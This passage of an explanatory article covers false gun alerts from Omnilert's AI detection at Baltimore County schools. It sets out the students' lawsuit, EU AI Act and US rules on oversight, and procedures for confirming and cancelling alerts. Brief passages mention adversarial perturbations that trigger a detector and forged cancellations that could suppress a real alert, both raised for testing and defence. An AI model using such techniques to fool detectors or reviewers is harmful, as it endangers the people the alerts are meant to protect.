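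Even a careful review may end in a police search if nobody can rule out a gun from the image. In November 2025, police responded to an Omnilert alert at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. They moved the students, searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), which draws on local television reports.

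### The lawsuit and the replies

On 17 November 2026, the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, the county's school board, and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, sets out their main claims: that Omnilert was negligent, that the school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that the police had no lawful grounds to stop and search the students.

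Their account matches the school system's on the main sequence of events but adds details that no court has tested yet. They allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error. They also allege that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation and sent the resource officer a screenshot of the video without checking whether the alert was still active. The Baltimore Focal's *Lawsuit* (2026) adds that six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21, two minutes before the school system says the first officer arrived.

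The students want damages and a court order. The order would bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or anything comparable, until they have trained their staff and set up adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

Omnilert told the Focal it couldn't comment on lawsuits, and the school system and police also declined to comment. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) also quotes the company as saying it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". The school system had already accepted the inspector general's recommendations. It said it had retrained all its administrators in November 2025, with the police taking part.

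Omnilert says its system worked as designed. That is true of the software, which is meant to flag possible guns for people to review and did so. But the company also sells the first human review, and its reviewers forwarded a picture that the school's officials rejected within two minutes. The reviewers may follow a rule to forward anything they can't rule out, which is reasonable if the alert then goes only to trained staff but much riskier if it goes to 15 phones at once.

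### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems, a legal category that depends mostly on what a system is for. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Providers must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

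A reviewer who can cancel an alert on a screen but can't stop the police from responding has only part of that authority. Kenwood exposed this weakness in practice, though a court would have to decide whether it would breach the Act.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, such as perturbed images. It does not set a perturbation budget or a maximum false alarm rate. A vendor could therefore report a test with random noise as evidence of robustness, although an optimised attack is much harder to resist. The buyer still has to ask which attacks the vendor tried.

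The Act's annex of high-risk uses does not list smoke detection or gun detection by name. The closest entry covers systems intended to dispatch emergency services, including police and firefighters, or to prioritize their dispatch. A detector that sends a fire engine on its own, or ranks alerts for a dispatcher, would probably qualify. A vendor whose software only shows pictures to a reviewer can argue that the reviewer does the dispatching. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only prepare a person's decision, if they pose no significant risk.

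Adding a human reviewer could therefore take a system out of the high-risk category and remove the duty to make sure that the review works. A regulator could reasonably decide that a gun detector whose alerts lead police to draw their weapons is still high-risk, but the wording is open to dispute.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't cover gun detectors that only detect objects, although a mistake by either kind of system can send armed officers to the wrong person.

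Some older systems, such as CICLOPE's original brightness rule, may not count as AI under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The neural network that Gonçalves and colleagues propose for checking CICLOPE's alerts would count.

The original text applied the duties for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so agencies need to check the amended timetable before relying on either date. The original text also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A fire service that wants protection sooner has to write it into the contract.

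### American rules and contracts

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. It could apply to a smoke detector run by the US Forest Service, but not to one run by Cal Fire or a school district.

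Federal regulators can also act against vendors that exaggerate. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapon scanners to schools, of making misleading claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement bars Evolv from making such claims without evidence and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it doesn't regulate what happens after an alert.

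Under the US Constitution, officers responding to an alert generally need reasonable suspicion about a particular person before they stop someone. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone should not be enough to justify a stop, and that police should not detain students merely for standing near the person in the picture. The Kenwood case may allow a court to decide how much a cancelled alert counts. The committee also supports a proposed AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to assess risks of this kind before schools used their systems, but the proposal covers only private companies.

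Until then, a school district can act most directly through its contract with the vendor. Baltimore County's three-year, $2.6 million agreement with Omnilert ends in 2027. A new agreement could require the vendor to keep the original frames for investigators and to report how many alerts show real guns, how many show replicas and how many show harmless objects. It could also require a test of both the software and the reviewers, using pictures without guns that contain perturbations optimised to trigger an alert.

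### Who may call the police, and how a cancellation reaches them

Only one desk should be able to turn an alert into a dispatch, and the police need to know which desk it is. If a principal or a resource officer passes on an alert, the precinct can ring that desk before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the precinct would have learned from this call that officials had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier. The rule should cover only reports based on the alert itself, so a teacher who has seen a gun should still call 911 immediately.

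The other recipients don't need the picture until a reviewer has confirmed the alert. If the gun is real, holding the picture back means the principal starts a lockdown later. In the Kenwood case the delay would have been about two minutes. A district that considers this too long could send an immediate notice without a picture, saying that a review is under way and whom to call.

A cancellation should appear on the picture itself, not in a separate message. The principal opened the link more than ten minutes after the officials cancelled the alert, so the page could already have shown "cancelled at 7:06" across the video. If she took a screenshot, as the students allege, it would have shown those words to the resource officer and the precinct.

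The Lawyers' Committee recommends that software automatically log each cancellation in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call began with an AI alert. It also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. These steps would also help fire services, because a crew that left during the review needs to know quickly that it can turn back. But an intruder who can forge cancellations could suppress a real alert, so the system has to verify who sent each cancellation and show that person's name to the other reviewers.

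The message to officers should also make clear when an alert is unconfirmed. "Camera software flagged a possible gun, and no person has confirmed it" accurately describes an unreviewed alert, but "a suspicious person with a weapon" does not. Officers who receive the first message may still approach with caution, but they have a reason to look at the student's hands before they act on it.

Reviewers can guard against automation bias by first looking at the whole frame without the detector's box or score and noting what they see. Someone who has written "two people on a bench, no visible weapon" is less likely to remember a gun that wasn't there. This may be too risky for smoke, because a reviewer without the box could miss a faint plume. A compromise is to show the box but require the reviewer to describe the smoke before confirming it.

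When reviewers cancel an alert, they should record whether they saw a harmless object or nothing at all. A faint perturbation would look to a reviewer like a high-confidence detection box around nothing. If one camera repeatedly produces such boxes, a technician should compare its original frames with the images that reached the detector.

Agencies can test their review process with unannounced drills. They can send out a harmless picture marked as a drill in the dispatch system, cancel it after a minute, and check whether anyone still reports it. Some of the pictures should contain a perturbation strong enough to trigger the detector. The dispatch desk has to know about the drill in advance so that a failed test ends with a phone call, without sending a police car.
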